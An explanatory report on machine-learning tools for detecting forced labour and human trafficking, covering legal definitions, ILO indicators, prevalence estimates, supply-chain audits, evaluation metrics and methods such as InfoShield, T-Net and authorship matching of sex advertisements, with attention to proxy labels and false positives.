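# AI tools for detecting forced labour and trafficking in supply chains

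## Forced labour, trafficking and how a detection system is judged

Police forces, customs agencies, companies and charities use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to look for forced labour and human trafficking. They search sex advertisements, job offers, fishing vessel tracks, satellite images, mineral shipments and supplier lists. The software flags an advertisement, person, vessel, site, supplier or shipment as suspect, but a flag is seldom proof. Developers have few confirmed cases to train their systems on, so most use a stand-in, such as an annotator's opinion or a phone number that recurs across many advertisements. The value of a flag depends on how closely the stand-in matches the legal definition of forced labour or trafficking.

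### The legal definitions

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defined forced labour in its Convention No. 29 of 1930 as any work or service that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person has not volunteered. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), explains both conditions. A threat is enough, even if nobody carries it out, and the employer can direct it at a relative or co-worker. Consent must be free and informed, so a recruiter who lies about a job has not obtained it. The worker must also remain free to leave. States can be perpetrators too, for example when a government compels citizens to work in the annual harvest.

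The definition of human trafficking comes from a United Nations treaty of 2000, the Palermo Protocol. For adults it has three parts:

- an act: recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person;
- a means: force, threats, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the person;
- a purpose: exploitation, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation, slavery and the removal of organs.

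For anyone under 18, the act and the purpose suffice. The exploitation need not have happened yet, as ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025) points out; the intention to exploit is enough. (Walk Free is a human rights group and IOM is the International Organization for Migration.)

Forced labour and trafficking often coincide. When a man travels abroad for a job that turns out to be a lie, and his employer then keeps his passport and threatens him if he stops work, he is a victim of both. If police stop the recruiter before the work begins, there is trafficking but no forced labour. A person born into a family in bonded labour may also be in forced labour although nobody recruited or moved them. Nobody knows how large the overlap is, because no comparable global estimate of trafficking exists.

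Neither definition covers sex work or irregular migration as such. An adult who sells sex by choice and can stop is not in forced labour, and has not been trafficked unless someone used force, deception or another of the listed means. This holds whether or not prostitution is legal locally. Trafficking does not require a border crossing, and a migrant who lacks papers but works freely is not a victim of trafficking or forced labour. An employer can, however, use the threat of deportation to coerce a worker without papers. Migrants make up 15% of adults in forced labour but only about 5% of the world's workforce, according to the ILO and IOE. Advertisements and travel records reveal sex work and migration far more readily than they reveal coercion, so a careless system will report sex work and migration as coercion.

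### The eleven indicators

An indicator is an observable sign thought to accompany forced labour or trafficking. The ILO has a standard list of eleven indicators for forced labour.

| Indicator | Typical form |
|---|---|
| Restriction of movement | Locks, guards or cameras keep workers in, beyond what safety requires |
| Abuse of vulnerability | The employer exploits a worker's dependence on the job for a visa, housing or land |
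| Deception | The work, pay, place or housing differs from the promise |
| Withholding of wages | The employer deliberately holds back pay so that workers cannot leave |
| Isolation | Workers have no transport or phone, or do not know where they are |
| Physical and sexual violence | Attacks on workers, their relatives or close associates, including abduction |
| Intimidation and threats | Threats to call the immigration authorities or to dismiss relatives |
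| Retention of identity documents | The employer or recruiter keeps passports or permits |
| Debt bondage | Workers must work off a debt, which the employer may inflate |
| Excessive overtime | Hours run past legal limits, without breaks or days off |
| Abusive living and working conditions | Degrading or dangerous work, overcrowded or unhealthy housing |

These are prompts for an investigation. The ILO and IOE attach no weights to them and warn that one or more may be present where there is no forced labour. Long hours and bad housing alone do not amount to forced labour. An investigator still has to establish that the work is involuntary and that someone is using coercion. According to the handbook, nobody can fully assess either without hearing from the workers or their representatives.

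A satellite image can show a remote site, and a ship's track can show months at sea, but no system that works from a distance can show whether a worker may quit. Even investigators on the ground can take a long time to find out. Freedom Collaborative's *Companies must be transparent on the limitations of audits* recounts a case from the Indian shrimp industry in which investigators soon found extreme heat and health risks. The campaign group Corporate Accountability Lab needed another year to establish that some workers were confined to dormitories that they could leave only occasionally.

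### How many people

According to Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. This total includes forced labour (27.6 million) and forced marriage (22 million). No newer global figure has replaced these, and the overview *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby, August 2026) still gives a total of around 50 million.

The 27.6 million people in forced labour amount to 3.5 per thousand, and 3.3 million of them are children. About 17.3 million work in the private economy outside commercial sexual exploitation, including 5.5 million in services such as trade, transport and hospitality, 3.2 million in manufacturing, 2.8 million in construction and 2.1 million in agriculture. Much construction and service work supplies local customers, so checks on traded goods could reach only part of the total even if they worked perfectly.

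The core of the estimate is a set of household surveys that the polling company Gallup ran in 68 countries between 2017 and 2020. Interviewers asked 77,914 people whether they or their immediate relatives had, for instance, had to work against their will for an employer or to repay a debt. Counting relatives extended the sample to 628,598 people. Because forced labour is rare, the questions covered five years, and the statisticians then converted the answers into a number for a single day:

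average number at any one time = number affected over the period × average share of the period spent in forced labour

ILO, Walk Free and IOM illustrate this with twelve imaginary people observed at five points in time. Five of them are in forced labour at some point, each for an average of three of the five points, so the average number in forced labour at any one time is 5 × 3/5 = 3.

Household surveys capture some forms of forced labour poorly. For commercial sexual exploitation and for children, the statisticians used case records from organisations that help trafficked people to estimate how common these forms were relative to adult labour exploitation, then scaled the survey estimates accordingly. For state-imposed labour, they started with the findings of an ILO supervisory committee and added other reports. They used a statistical model to produce estimates for countries without surveys.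 The figure for adult labour exploitation is therefore the best supported. The figure for sexual exploitation relies on records of people whom organisations had already found, who may differ from those who remain undetected.

### Where forced labour sits in a supply chain

To make a cotton T-shirt, a farm grows the cotton, a gin separates the fibre from the seed, a mill spins it into yarn, and another mill knits and dyes the fabric. A factory then cuts and sews the shirt, a brand buys it, and a shop sells it. Companies count the tiers backwards from the brand: the sewing factory is tier 1, the fabric mill tier 2, the spinning mill tier 3, and the gin and the farm are further back. The brand usually has a contract only with tier 1 and may not know who the others are. Gins and mills also mix cotton from many farms, so even a mill owner may be unable to name the source of a given bale. Labour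 agencies are not in any tier but can supply workers to all of these businesses.

Companies have mostly checked for abuses through social audits, in which an inspector, often from a commercial firm, visits a workplace and compares it with a code of conduct. A review of the academic research, *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (LeBaron, Rühmkorf and colleagues, 2022), found that most audits stop at tier 1. Most forced labour in supply chains is further down, among subcontractors, homeworkers, raw material producers and labour agencies, according to the Ethical Trading Initiative's *Identifying forced labour*. No good figure exists for this share because the published global estimates are broken down by sector, not by tier.

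Audits also miss recruitment abuses, because recruitment is over before the auditor arrives. A worker who borrowed from an agent at home to pay for the job appears on the factory's payroll as an ordinary employee, and LeBaron and colleagues found that debts from before arrival fall outside the scope of a typical audit. The factory manager may not know about these debts either. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), based on investigations of clothing suppliers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, reports that recruiters sometimes hide abuses from the supplier.

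Audits also miss things at tier 1. Auditors cannot open locked drawers or investigate false records, and some suppliers coach workers, keep a second set of books or tell people to stay at home that day. In one study that LeBaron and colleagues cite, different firms audited the same sites, in some cases only days apart, and their ratings ranged from "major deficiencies" to "good". The review concludes that the audit model is broken and that the money would be better spent on worker-led monitoring. ILO and IOE are more hopeful about workplace checks, provided that companies compare documents with site visits and worker interviews. Audit reports are a plentiful source of training data for machine learning, but a model trained on them will miss the same things the auditors miss.

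### From data to flag

The systems follow very similar steps but work on quite different material. For example, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, built a model that rates online job advertisements, while Joo, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries*, built one that rates fishing vessels.

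1. Developers collect data: the text and images of advertisements in the first case, the position signals that ships broadcast in the second.
2. They turn each record into features, which are quantities that a program can compare. An advertisement might have a readability score and a count of risky phrases; a vessel might have its hours at sea and its number of foreign port visits.
3. They attach labels, the answers from which the program learns, such as "trafficking" or "not trafficking". A label that rests on a stand-in and not on a confirmed case is a proxy label.
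4. The program finds combinations of features that go with each label and gives every new record a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the positive examples. It is not automatically a probability, so 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of forced labour.
5. Someone sets a threshold, and each record that scores above it becomes a flag.
6. A person receives the flag and decides what to do about it.

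Setting the threshold for flagging a case is a policy choice as much as a technical one, because a lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones.

### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a system screens 1,000 suppliers, of which 50 use forced labour. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No forced labour | 95 | 855 | 950 |
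| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all screened cases that are truly positive, here 50 of 1,000 (5%). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, 40 of 50 (80%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag, 855 of 950 (90%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 135 (about 30%). The other 95 flags are false positives.

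A developer could truthfully advertise this system as having 80% recall and 90% specificity, even though seven in ten of the suppliers it flags would not have committed the crime. If the crime were rarer, precision would be lower still, even with recall and specificity unchanged. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is misleading here because this system scores 89.5%, while one that never flagged anybody would score 95%.

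The bottom half of such a table requires confirmed negatives, which are even harder to find than confirmed positives. One credible testimony or a prosecution can establish that a ship used forced labour, but showing that it did not would require ruling out coercion of every crew member for the whole period, including the months at sea. Joo and colleagues counted in vessel-years (one vessel in one calendar year). They had 72 with reports of forced labour, 107,256 of unknown status, and 53 in which government inspectors had certified the vessel's working conditions. They kept those 53 for a separate check and did not train on them, because an inspection cannot guarantee what happens after the ship sails.

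Their solution was positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program trains on known positives and cases of unknown status, without confirmed negatives. Developers can estimate recall by testing the system on known positives that they held back from training, but they cannot calculate precision directly because nobody knows how many of the flagged vessels of unknown status used forced labour. Recall estimates also need to be interpreted cautiously, since the known cases come from wherever journalists and charities happened to look.

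Siraj and colleagues are only an apparent exception, because their 300 legitimate advertisements have proxy labels. For these, experts at anti-slavery charities vetted the employer's reputation and compliance with regulations, which gives an informed opinion about the employer rather than a record of what happened to the people hired. The 164 deceptive advertisements have stronger backing, since the charities had linked each one, through their own casework, to a worker who ended up in forced labour.

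### Who receives the flag

Police may use a flag to open an investigation or to choose which advertisers to contact. Customs officers may hold a shipment where import law bars goods made with forced labour. A company may question the supplier, send an auditor, demand changes or end the contract, while a charity may send outreach workers or warn jobseekers. Port inspectors and coastguards can use flags to decide which vessels to board, and online platforms can take down an advertisement. Joo and colleagues accept that their method may overestimate the number of offending vessels, but see little harm in that as long as authorities use the results to guide inspections and not as evidence in court. Their argument is reasonable when a port inspector boards a ship, finds nothing and leaves, but much weaker when a customs officer holds a small exporter's cargo for weeks, or when a police visit ends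 with the deportation of a worker who was never coerced.

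## How sex advertisements are grouped and scored

Police officers looking for sex trafficking have long read escort advertisements one by one, watching for suspicious phrases and then searching for other advertisements with the same phone number. But a single website can carry hundreds of thousands of advertisements, as Nair, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-NET*, so nobody can read them all. Software collects the advertisements, groups those that probably come from the same source, and shows investigators the most suspicious groups.

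Grouping assumes that if one person writes advertisements for several victims, the texts should resemble each other. *InfoShield* (Lee, Vajiac and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 56% of trafficking victims had no say in their advertisements, and an estimate that the average pimp controls four to six people. However, massage businesses and spammers also post batches of similar advertisements, and two independent sex workers may share a phone or copy a text, so linking two advertisements to one author does not show that the author coerced anybody.

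### From web page to search screen

An invented advertisement might read "Mia new in town ask about moonlight special" and include a photograph and a phone number. A scraper, a program that visits web pages and saves their contents, copies the text and picture along with the date and city.

A second program extracts details that could link this advertisement to others, mainly phone numbers, names and email addresses. Many advertisers deliberately make this hard, for instance by spelling out some of the digits. *Network-theoretic information extraction quality assessment in the human trafficking domain* calls the task "extremely challenging" and adds that researchers lack reliable reference data to check the results against. Early systems, such as the one in *An Entity Resolution Approach to Isolate Instances of Human Trafficking Online* (Nagpal, Miller and colleagues, 2015), relied on hand-written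 search patterns. Newer ones add neural networks. For example, the name extractor NEAT, which T-Net uses, combines rules and a dictionary with a language model.

The software gives each picture a perceptual hash, a short code that reflects its broad pattern of light and dark. A resized copy usually gets the same or nearly the same code, so the software can find reused pictures quickly.

The software then builds a graph, a network in which lines join items that occur together. If Mia's advertisement shares a phone number with a second one, and the second shares a photograph with a third, all three fall into one connected component, even though the first and third have nothing in common. One advertiser may have posted all three, or strangers may have copied the photograph from each other. In large collections, accidental links can join many unrelated advertisers into one "giant component",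 which investigators can't use until someone breaks it up.

The next step is to score the groups. Much of the early work on this was done in Memex, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to build search tools for parts of the web that ordinary search engines cover badly. Hundman, Gowda and colleagues (2018) describe in *Always Lurking* a system they developed over three years within Memex. It gave each set of escort advertisements a single score within a fixed range, where a higher score meant a greater risk that the activity was involuntary. Other teams at the time scored advertisements individually. Later researchers mostly moved away from both designs and began by looking for clusters of similar text, partly because labelled examples are expensive and advertisers keep changing their vocabulary.

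Finally, an investigator searches the results. Lee and colleagues show a censored version of a real cluster, in which the software condensed 22 advertisements into one text with gaps for the personal description, hours, preferences and price, so an investigator can read one text instead of 22. TrafficVis, a visual search screen built on the same method, also lets users mark a cluster as spam or a scam, according to Route Fifty's *Algorithm Analyzes Escort Ads to Detect Human Trafficking* (2022).

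### Near-duplicate text: InfoShield and DeltaShield

InfoShield looks for small groups of advertisements with almost the same wording. It first needs to know which words are distinctive, and for this it uses a standard measure called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

score of a word in an advertisement = (times the word occurs ÷ words in the advertisement) × log(advertisements in the collection ÷ advertisements containing the word)

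Suppose a collection of 10,000 advertisements includes Mia's and a second invented one, "Lena new in town ask about moonlight special". Both have eight words. The scores below use invented counts and natural logarithms.

| Word | Advertisements containing it | Logarithm | Score in Mia's | Score in Lena's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| town | 2,500 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
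| Mia | 100 | 4.61 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Lena | 100 | 4.61 | 0 | 0.58 |
| moonlight | 2 | 8.52 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

"Moonlight" scores highest because only these two advertisements contain it. InfoShield scores phrases of up to five words the same way and keeps the highest-scoring phrases from each advertisement. It then puts any two advertisements that share one of these phrases into the same rough cluster. This rule is deliberately loose, so if "Mia" were among the top phrases, it would add 99 other advertisements that happen to use the name.

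A second stage cleans up the rough clusters by asking how briefly a computer could store them. InfoShield looks for the templates (shared texts with gaps, or "slots") that minimise

total cost = cost of storing the templates + cost of storing each advertisement's differences from its template

The two advertisements take 16 words to store separately. With the template "* new in town ask about moonlight special", the computer stores only nine: seven shared words and two names. The calculation also counts the space needed for bookkeeping, such as the position of the slot, but the template still saves space, so InfoShield keeps it. Using the template to store an unrelated advertisement that mentions a Mia would not save space, so InfoShield leaves that advertisement out of the group. Because InfoShield groups advertisements by whether a template saves space, the user does not have to choose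 a similarity threshold. Lee and colleagues processed four million tweets this way in about eight hours on a laptop.

InfoShield gives no risk score. In their tests, Lee and colleagues counted every advertisement it placed in a template as flagged, and compared these flags with experts' labels.

| Test set | Advertisements | Labelled as trafficking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking10k | 10,265 | 3,360 | 84.8% | 50.7% |
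| Cluster Trafficking | 157,258 | 50,985 | 85.4% | 99.8% |

Precision here is the share of advertisements with near-duplicates that were themselves labelled as trafficking by experts. These labels are proxies based on expert opinion. The very high recall on Cluster Trafficking is less impressive than it looks, because InfoShield is designed to find clusters and the experts had labelled whole clusters, including the advertisements of 96 massage parlours. On Trafficking10k, where annotators had judged advertisements individually, InfoShield missed about half of those labelled as trafficking. An older neural network trained on labelled examples from the same set had lower precision (71.4%) but higher recall (62.2%).

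McGill University's *Using online ads to spot human trafficking* correctly gives the precision as 85%, which means that about 15 of every 100 flags are false positives by the experts' labels. The published rates imply roughly 2,000 flagged advertisements on Trafficking10k, about 300 of them without a trafficking label, and more than 8,000 wrong flags on Cluster Trafficking. Route Fifty repeats the 85% figure but adds that the researchers reported no false positives. The paper reports no such result. It says that the researchers want to avoid false positives "at all costs", because police had abandoned earlier tools over wrong flags, and Route Fifty appears to have reported this aim as a finding.

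InfoShield has to process the whole collection at once, which is impractical when new advertisements arrive daily. *DeltaShield* (Vajiac, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to work in batches. It uses the advertisements seen so far to calculate how rare a phrase is. It then compares each new advertisement with the existing templates in its rough cluster, starting with the one that shares the most words, and accepts the first template that reduces the storage needed. If none does, the advertisement can start a new template.

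Vajiac and colleagues measured how closely DeltaShield's rough clusters agreed with InfoShield's, on a scale where 100 means identical grouping and 0 means no better than chance. The agreement was 97.1 on Trafficking10k and 99.2 on Cluster Trafficking. DeltaShield, the faster method, therefore loses little in the first stage, but these scores don't measure whether either method finds trafficking. Lee and colleagues compared InfoShield's final clusters with the experts' clusters and found an agreement of only 43.1 on the same scale. InfoShield therefore often grouped advertisements differently from the experts, even where it flagged the same ones.

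### Graph learning over clusters: T-Net

Nair and colleagues built T-Net on top of InfoShield to connect clusters that come from the same advertiser but are worded differently, which InfoShield cannot do. Each InfoShield cluster becomes a point in a graph, and a line joins two clusters that share a phone number, email address or social media account. The researchers describe each cluster with twelve numbers, such as how many advertisements, phone numbers, locations and names it contains and how many advertisements appear per week.

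T-Net sorts the clusters into three classes: trafficking, independent sex work and spam. An investigation can take months or years to confirm a single case, so Nair and colleagues wrote simple rules that set the training labels by majority vote. A cluster gets a vote for trafficking if it advertises four or more people, for independent work if it states a sex worker's own limits, and for spam if it covers cities across the country. On the real advertisements, the rules were right only 53% of the time on average.

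The model is a graph neural network, which mixes information between neighbouring points. For each cluster, the first layer averages the neighbours' values for each feature. If a cluster has two neighbours, one advertising four people and the other six, the average for that feature is five. The layer then multiplies the averages by weights learned during training. Further layers repeat the mixing, and the last one produces a score for each of the three classes.

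Two additions are meant to limit the damage from bad training labels. The first is intended to give more weight to clusters on which the rules agree. The second, contrastive learning, trains the network to give similar numerical descriptions to clusters from the same densely connected part of the graph, and different ones to artificial clusters with shuffled features.

The test on real data used 10,199 advertisements that collaborators in the field had labelled by hand. These formed 438 clusters, of which 231 were trafficking, 198 independent sex work and 9 spam. Nair and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and are low if either is low. T-Net scored 0.83 for trafficking, 0.66 for independent sex work and 0.13 for spam. Its weighted average was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the best competing method. The averages varied by about 0.16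 across five different splits of the data, so a lead of 0.07 on so few clusters is weak evidence that T-Net is better.

A second test used 7,236 clusters based on advertisements that the researchers had generated with the language model GPT-3.5. T-Net scored 0.64 for trafficking and 0.90 for independent sex work. The researchers had inserted the signs of trafficking themselves, following the same rules that produced the training labels, so the test measures whether T-Net can recover planted signs. In this test, T-Net misclassified a smaller share of independent sex work as trafficking than any other method that detected trafficking at all. Nair and colleagues rightly measure this error separately, because an average can hide it.

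### Matching authors by their style

Advertisements cannot be linked by copied text or shared contact details if the advertiser rewrites each one and leaves out the phone number. In *IDTraffickers*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) found phone numbers in only 202,439 (39%) of 513,705 advertisements from Backpage, an American classified advertising site that closed in 2018. They trained a language model to recognise authors by their style, including punctuation, emojis and word choice.

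For training, the researchers treated advertisements connected by phone numbers as the work of one "vendor", then removed vendors with fewer than five advertisements. This left 87,595 advertisements from 5,244 vendors. They masked the phone numbers in the text so that the model could not use them to identify the vendor. The phone number is thus a proxy label for authorship, and the data has no labels for trafficking.

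Researchers tested the model in two ways. In the first test, the model had to choose which of the 5,244 known vendors wrote an advertisement. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.87. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the vendors' F1 scores, so small vendors counted as much as large ones. In the second test, the model searched for advertisements in a similar style. If a vendor had ten other advertisements in the collection, the researchers checked how many of the top ten results were that vendor's. The average share, called R-precision, was 0.885, compared with 0.16 before the model had trained on this data.

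The search test used new advertisements from vendors whose other advertisements were in the training data. It therefore does not measure how well the model would do with an unknown vendor, which is the usual situation for police. The results were also worse for vendors with few advertisements.

Some of the model's apparent errors may be correct matches. For example, it confused two vendors who both used long rows of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. They may be two people with similar habits or one person with two phones, and the labels don't show which. Saxena and colleagues advise police to use the matches to aid investigations, not as direct evidence.

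Saxena (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, extends the method to pictures because an advertiser's photographs may share backgrounds, poses or clothing. The data are 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from seven US cities. Adding images improved the text-only model's search results by 5.43%. The thesis also lists AI-generated text among the things that could limit the method on other sites. If many advertisers use the same chatbot to write their ads, texts from different advertisers will have a similar style.

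The Backpage advertisements were about a decade old by then. In *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a newer and much larger set of 19.8 million unique texts, taken from 240 million advertisements posted on several sites between June 2020 and February 2025. They suspected that standard language models do badly on such texts because of the emojis, poor grammar and deliberately disguised words.

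1. They trained new models from scratch on the 19.8 million texts by hiding some of the words and having the models predict them.
2. They built a graph that linked texts to the perceptual hashes of the pictures posted with them. Leaving aside the giant component, they assumed that each of the 1.9 million remaining components belonged to one poster.
3. They gave the models sets of three texts, two from the same component and one from another, and trained them to represent the first two as more alike. The third text had to resemble the first to some degree, so that the models could not succeed just by spotting common keywords.
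4. They tested the models on a million pairs of texts, 200,000 from the same component and 800,000 from different ones. The task was to decide which pairs had the same source.

For comparison, Freeman and colleagues also trained three general-purpose language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, on the sets of three. The custom models scored higher than all of them on accuracy, recall and F1, with same-source pairs as the positive cases. They also scored higher on ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a random same-source pair a higher score than a random different-source pair.

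A program that always answered "different" would reach 80% accuracy. The custom models improved most on recall, where the other approaches struggled most. RoBERTa and ModernBERT did better than BERT. Freeman and colleagues found that plain TF-IDF was surprisingly accurate and beat two ready-made models that had no extra training on advertisements. Training the custom models for longer helped, but most of the gain came within the first three to five passes through the data.

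The models learned to predict whether advertisements belong to the same component of the graph. If strangers used the same stock photograph, the graph groups them as one poster, and a model can score well by reproducing the mistake. Freeman and colleagues doubt the labels in IDTraffickers because earlier research had shown that phone numbers and text alone miss connections that pictures reveal. Their own labels are probably more complete, but nobody has checked them against known authors either.

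The researchers also used their best model to break up giant components in a separate public collection of over 10 million advertisements. They removed links between texts whose similarity fell below a threshold, which split the components into smaller and more coherent groups. Raising the threshold produces more and smaller groups. No independent record showed who had posted each advertisement, so the researchers could not tell how many of the removed links were wrong. Freeman and colleagues say that their method addresses common authorship and does not predict trafficking.

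### The tools that police use

Three commercial or charitable search tools are well known. Traffic Jam, from Marinus Analytics, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, lets investigators search advertisements by details such as a phone number or a face. Spotlight, from the American child protection charity Thorn, concentrates on advertisements that may offer minors. TellFinder, which the Canadian company Uncharted Software developed as part of Memex, groups advertisements that share text, contact details or pictures. Public descriptions of these tools explain what an investigator can search for but do not establish how often the results are right.

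Cara Jones, an employee of Marinus Analytics, co-wrote the papers on InfoShield, DeltaShield and T-Net, and the company supplied the Cluster Trafficking data. It is plausible that Traffic Jam uses similar methods, but the 85% precision was measured on the research version of InfoShield with two labelled test sets, not on a police tool.

An outsider can, in principle, check the InfoShield figure, because Lee and colleagues published their code and researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement can obtain the data. Claims about how many victims a tool has found are much harder to check. Marinus Analytics and Thorn have both publicised totals in the thousands, but no one can verify a total without a list of cases and a definition of "identified". The word could mean that police met a person and confirmed coercion, or only that an investigator attached a name to an advertisement. A credible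 count would also need evidence that the software made a difference, since police may already have known about the person.

Court records allow a better check, but only of one case at a time. Nair and colleagues cite *R. v. Moazami*, a 2014 Canadian case that ended in the conviction of a trafficker who had advertised nine girls and two women on escort websites. The case confirms that traffickers use these sites, but Nair and colleagues do not credit any software with finding the victims. To support a claim about a tool, a court record would have to show which search an investigator ran, what it returned and what police later confirmed.

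## Whether signs in advertisements point to trafficking

Developers get proxy labels for sex advertisements in two main ways. Some ask experts to read the advertisements and give an opinion. Others assume that advertisements belong together if they share a "hard identifier", usually a phone number or email address. Both methods can mislabel an independent sex worker as a trafficking victim.

### Opinions and phone numbers as labels

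The best-known set of expert opinions is Trafficking10k, one of the two collections Lee and colleagues used to test InfoShield. Annotators rated each advertisement on a seven-level scale, from certain that it did not involve trafficking to certain that it did, with "unsure" in the middle. Researchers who need yes-or-no labels for a test have to reduce the seven levels to two, so a weak suspicion can count as much as certainty.

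Labels of this kind can make a false belief look true. Suppose annotators think that "new in town" is a warning sign. They will tend to mark advertisements with that phrase as trafficking, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. The model will then score well against the same annotators' labels, whether or not the phrase has anything to do with trafficking.

A shared phone number is good evidence that advertisements are connected, but treating it as evidence of trafficking requires a further assumption. Hundman and colleagues, who built a risk-scoring system in the Memex programme, took phone numbers and similar identifiers from police cases of known or suspected trafficking. They used these to retrieve advertisements, which they labelled as positive examples. If a woman in one of these cases had shared her phone with a friend who worked independently, the friend's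 advertisements could have been labelled positive too. Even one person's advertisements may not all belong under the same label. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021), in *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, note that people who sell sex may be under a trafficker's control at some times and work independently at others.

Shared text has similar problems, since a copywriter who works for several sex workers may reuse the same phrases. Two women who rent a flat together for safety may also list the same phone number and describe the same rooms.

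### Signs in 17,362 British advertisements

In *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market*, Giommoni and Ikwu (2021) counted how often supposed signs of trafficking appear in online advertisements for sex. In the first week of February 2020, they collected every active profile on the largest British site for such advertisements and kept the 17,362 in which women offered to meet male clients in person.

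The researchers started with a list of more than 50 indicators from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Most were no use, because an advertisement does not show whether a woman is afraid, sees her family or feels unable to leave. The researchers found rough equivalents for a few and added two signs meant to catch the exploitation of minors, for a total of ten.

| Sign in the advertisement | What it might suggest | Share of advertisements |
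|---|---|---|
| Unprotected or violent services | She cannot refuse them | 70.6% |
| Clients must come to her ("in-call" only) | Someone controls her movements | 28.0% |
| Words such as "young" or "petite" | She is under 18 | 3.7% |
| Text very similar to another advertisement | One person controls several women | 1.2% |
| Stays of under five days in different places | Someone moves her between brothels | 1.0% |
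| Phone number shared with another advertisement | One person controls several women | 0.8% |
| Smallest dress size | She is under 18 | 0.6% |
| "We", "she" or "they" | One person controls several women | 0.07% |
| Same movements as another sex worker | She travels in a controlled group | 0.06% |
| Very low price | She receives little or no pay | 0.02% |

About 81% of the advertisements had at least one sign. Most had exactly one (58.6%), 20.9% had two, 1.4% had three, and six advertisements had four. (Some totals differ slightly between parts of the paper.) Flagging four in five advertisements does little to narrow a search. Two common signs account for most of the flagged advertisements, and the other eight together appear in at most 7.4% of all advertisements.

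Looking for combinations of signs does not help much to identify trafficking either. Of the 3,882 advertisements with two or more signs, 3,230 combined risky services with in-call work. Giommoni and Ikwu point out that independent sex workers have reasons to choose both, since clients pay extra for unprotected sex and seeing clients at their own place avoids the risks of going somewhere unfamiliar.

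The researchers also found 140 sex workers who shared 30 phone numbers. Half of the numbers had two users each, but two numbers had 15 each. The researchers had removed multiple accounts of the same person, so these were different people, though they may have been friends or worked through the same escort agency or massage parlour. Only two or three advertisements shared both a phone number and very similar text with others. If both signs were good measures of control by one person, they should appear together much more often.

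Other studies that Giommoni and Ikwu review produced different counts. In one, 82% of escort advertisements on the Hawaiian pages of Backpage had at least one sign of trafficking. In another, 15% of 216 advertisements had four or more. The researchers used different lists of signs, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how common trafficking is. Counts of this kind also cannot show whether a sign is more common in trafficking than in independent sex work, because that comparison requires advertisements from both, with some record of which is which.

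### Signs tested against closed cases

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, funded a comparison of this kind. Kristina Lugo-Graulich of the Justice Research and Statistics Association led the study, which worked as follows:

1. Police and prosecutors supplied files on closed cases that involved escort advertisements. Some were trafficking cases, and others concerned related matters such as prostitution.
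2. The researchers read the files for evidence of each element of the federal definition of sex trafficking: force, fraud or coercion, or a victim under 18. They did not rely on the charges, because prosecutors often drop a trafficking charge or accept a plea to a lesser one.
3. They collected the advertisements that belonged to each case, partly from archives of scraped pages, and recorded which signs each one contained.
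4. They tested which signs were more common in the trafficking cases, allowing for the presence of other signs.
5. They discussed the design and the results with three groups: trafficking survivors, sex workers who had not been trafficked, and professionals such as investigators and victim advocates.

The project published two versions of its results, using different samples. Its 2022 report, which the National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024) summarises, tested 27 signs in over 1,600 escort and massage advertisements from cases in seven states. *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification* (Lugo-Graulich, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 250 signs in 1,263 advertisements from four states. The same four signs predicted trafficking in both versions, but because both samples come from the same project, the second result does not independently confirm the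 first. The effect sizes below are from the police guide, which goes with the first version.

Lugo-Graulich and Meyer express these sizes as "times as likely", but they are almost certainly odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds of trafficking with and without a sign. In *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, Lugo-Graulich (2023) published sampling notes with the data for the journal article. These notes refer to logistic regression, and researchers normally report its results as odds ratios. The sample's makeup also suggests odds ratios, because about three quarters of the advertisements came from trafficking cases. If a sign made trafficking 12 times as probable, fewer than one in twelve advertisements without the sign could have come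 from such cases, which is hard to reconcile with so high an overall share.

If 5% of advertisements without a particular sign involve trafficking, their odds are 0.053. An odds ratio of 12 gives odds of 0.63 for advertisements with the sign, which is a probability of 39%. Multiplying the 5% itself by 12 would wrongly give 60%. Starting from 75%, the same odds ratio gives 97%. The last two columns of the table apply this calculation to each sign, using both starting values only as illustrations.

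| Sign | Reported size | Probability with the sign, if 5% without | Probability with the sign, if 75% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number disguised, e.g. with emojis or spelled-out digits | almost 12 | 39% | 97% |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | over 5 | 21% | 94% |
| Assurances of trustworthiness, e.g. "photos 100% me" | over 4 | 17% | 92% |
| Language suggesting youth | over 4 | 17% | 92% |

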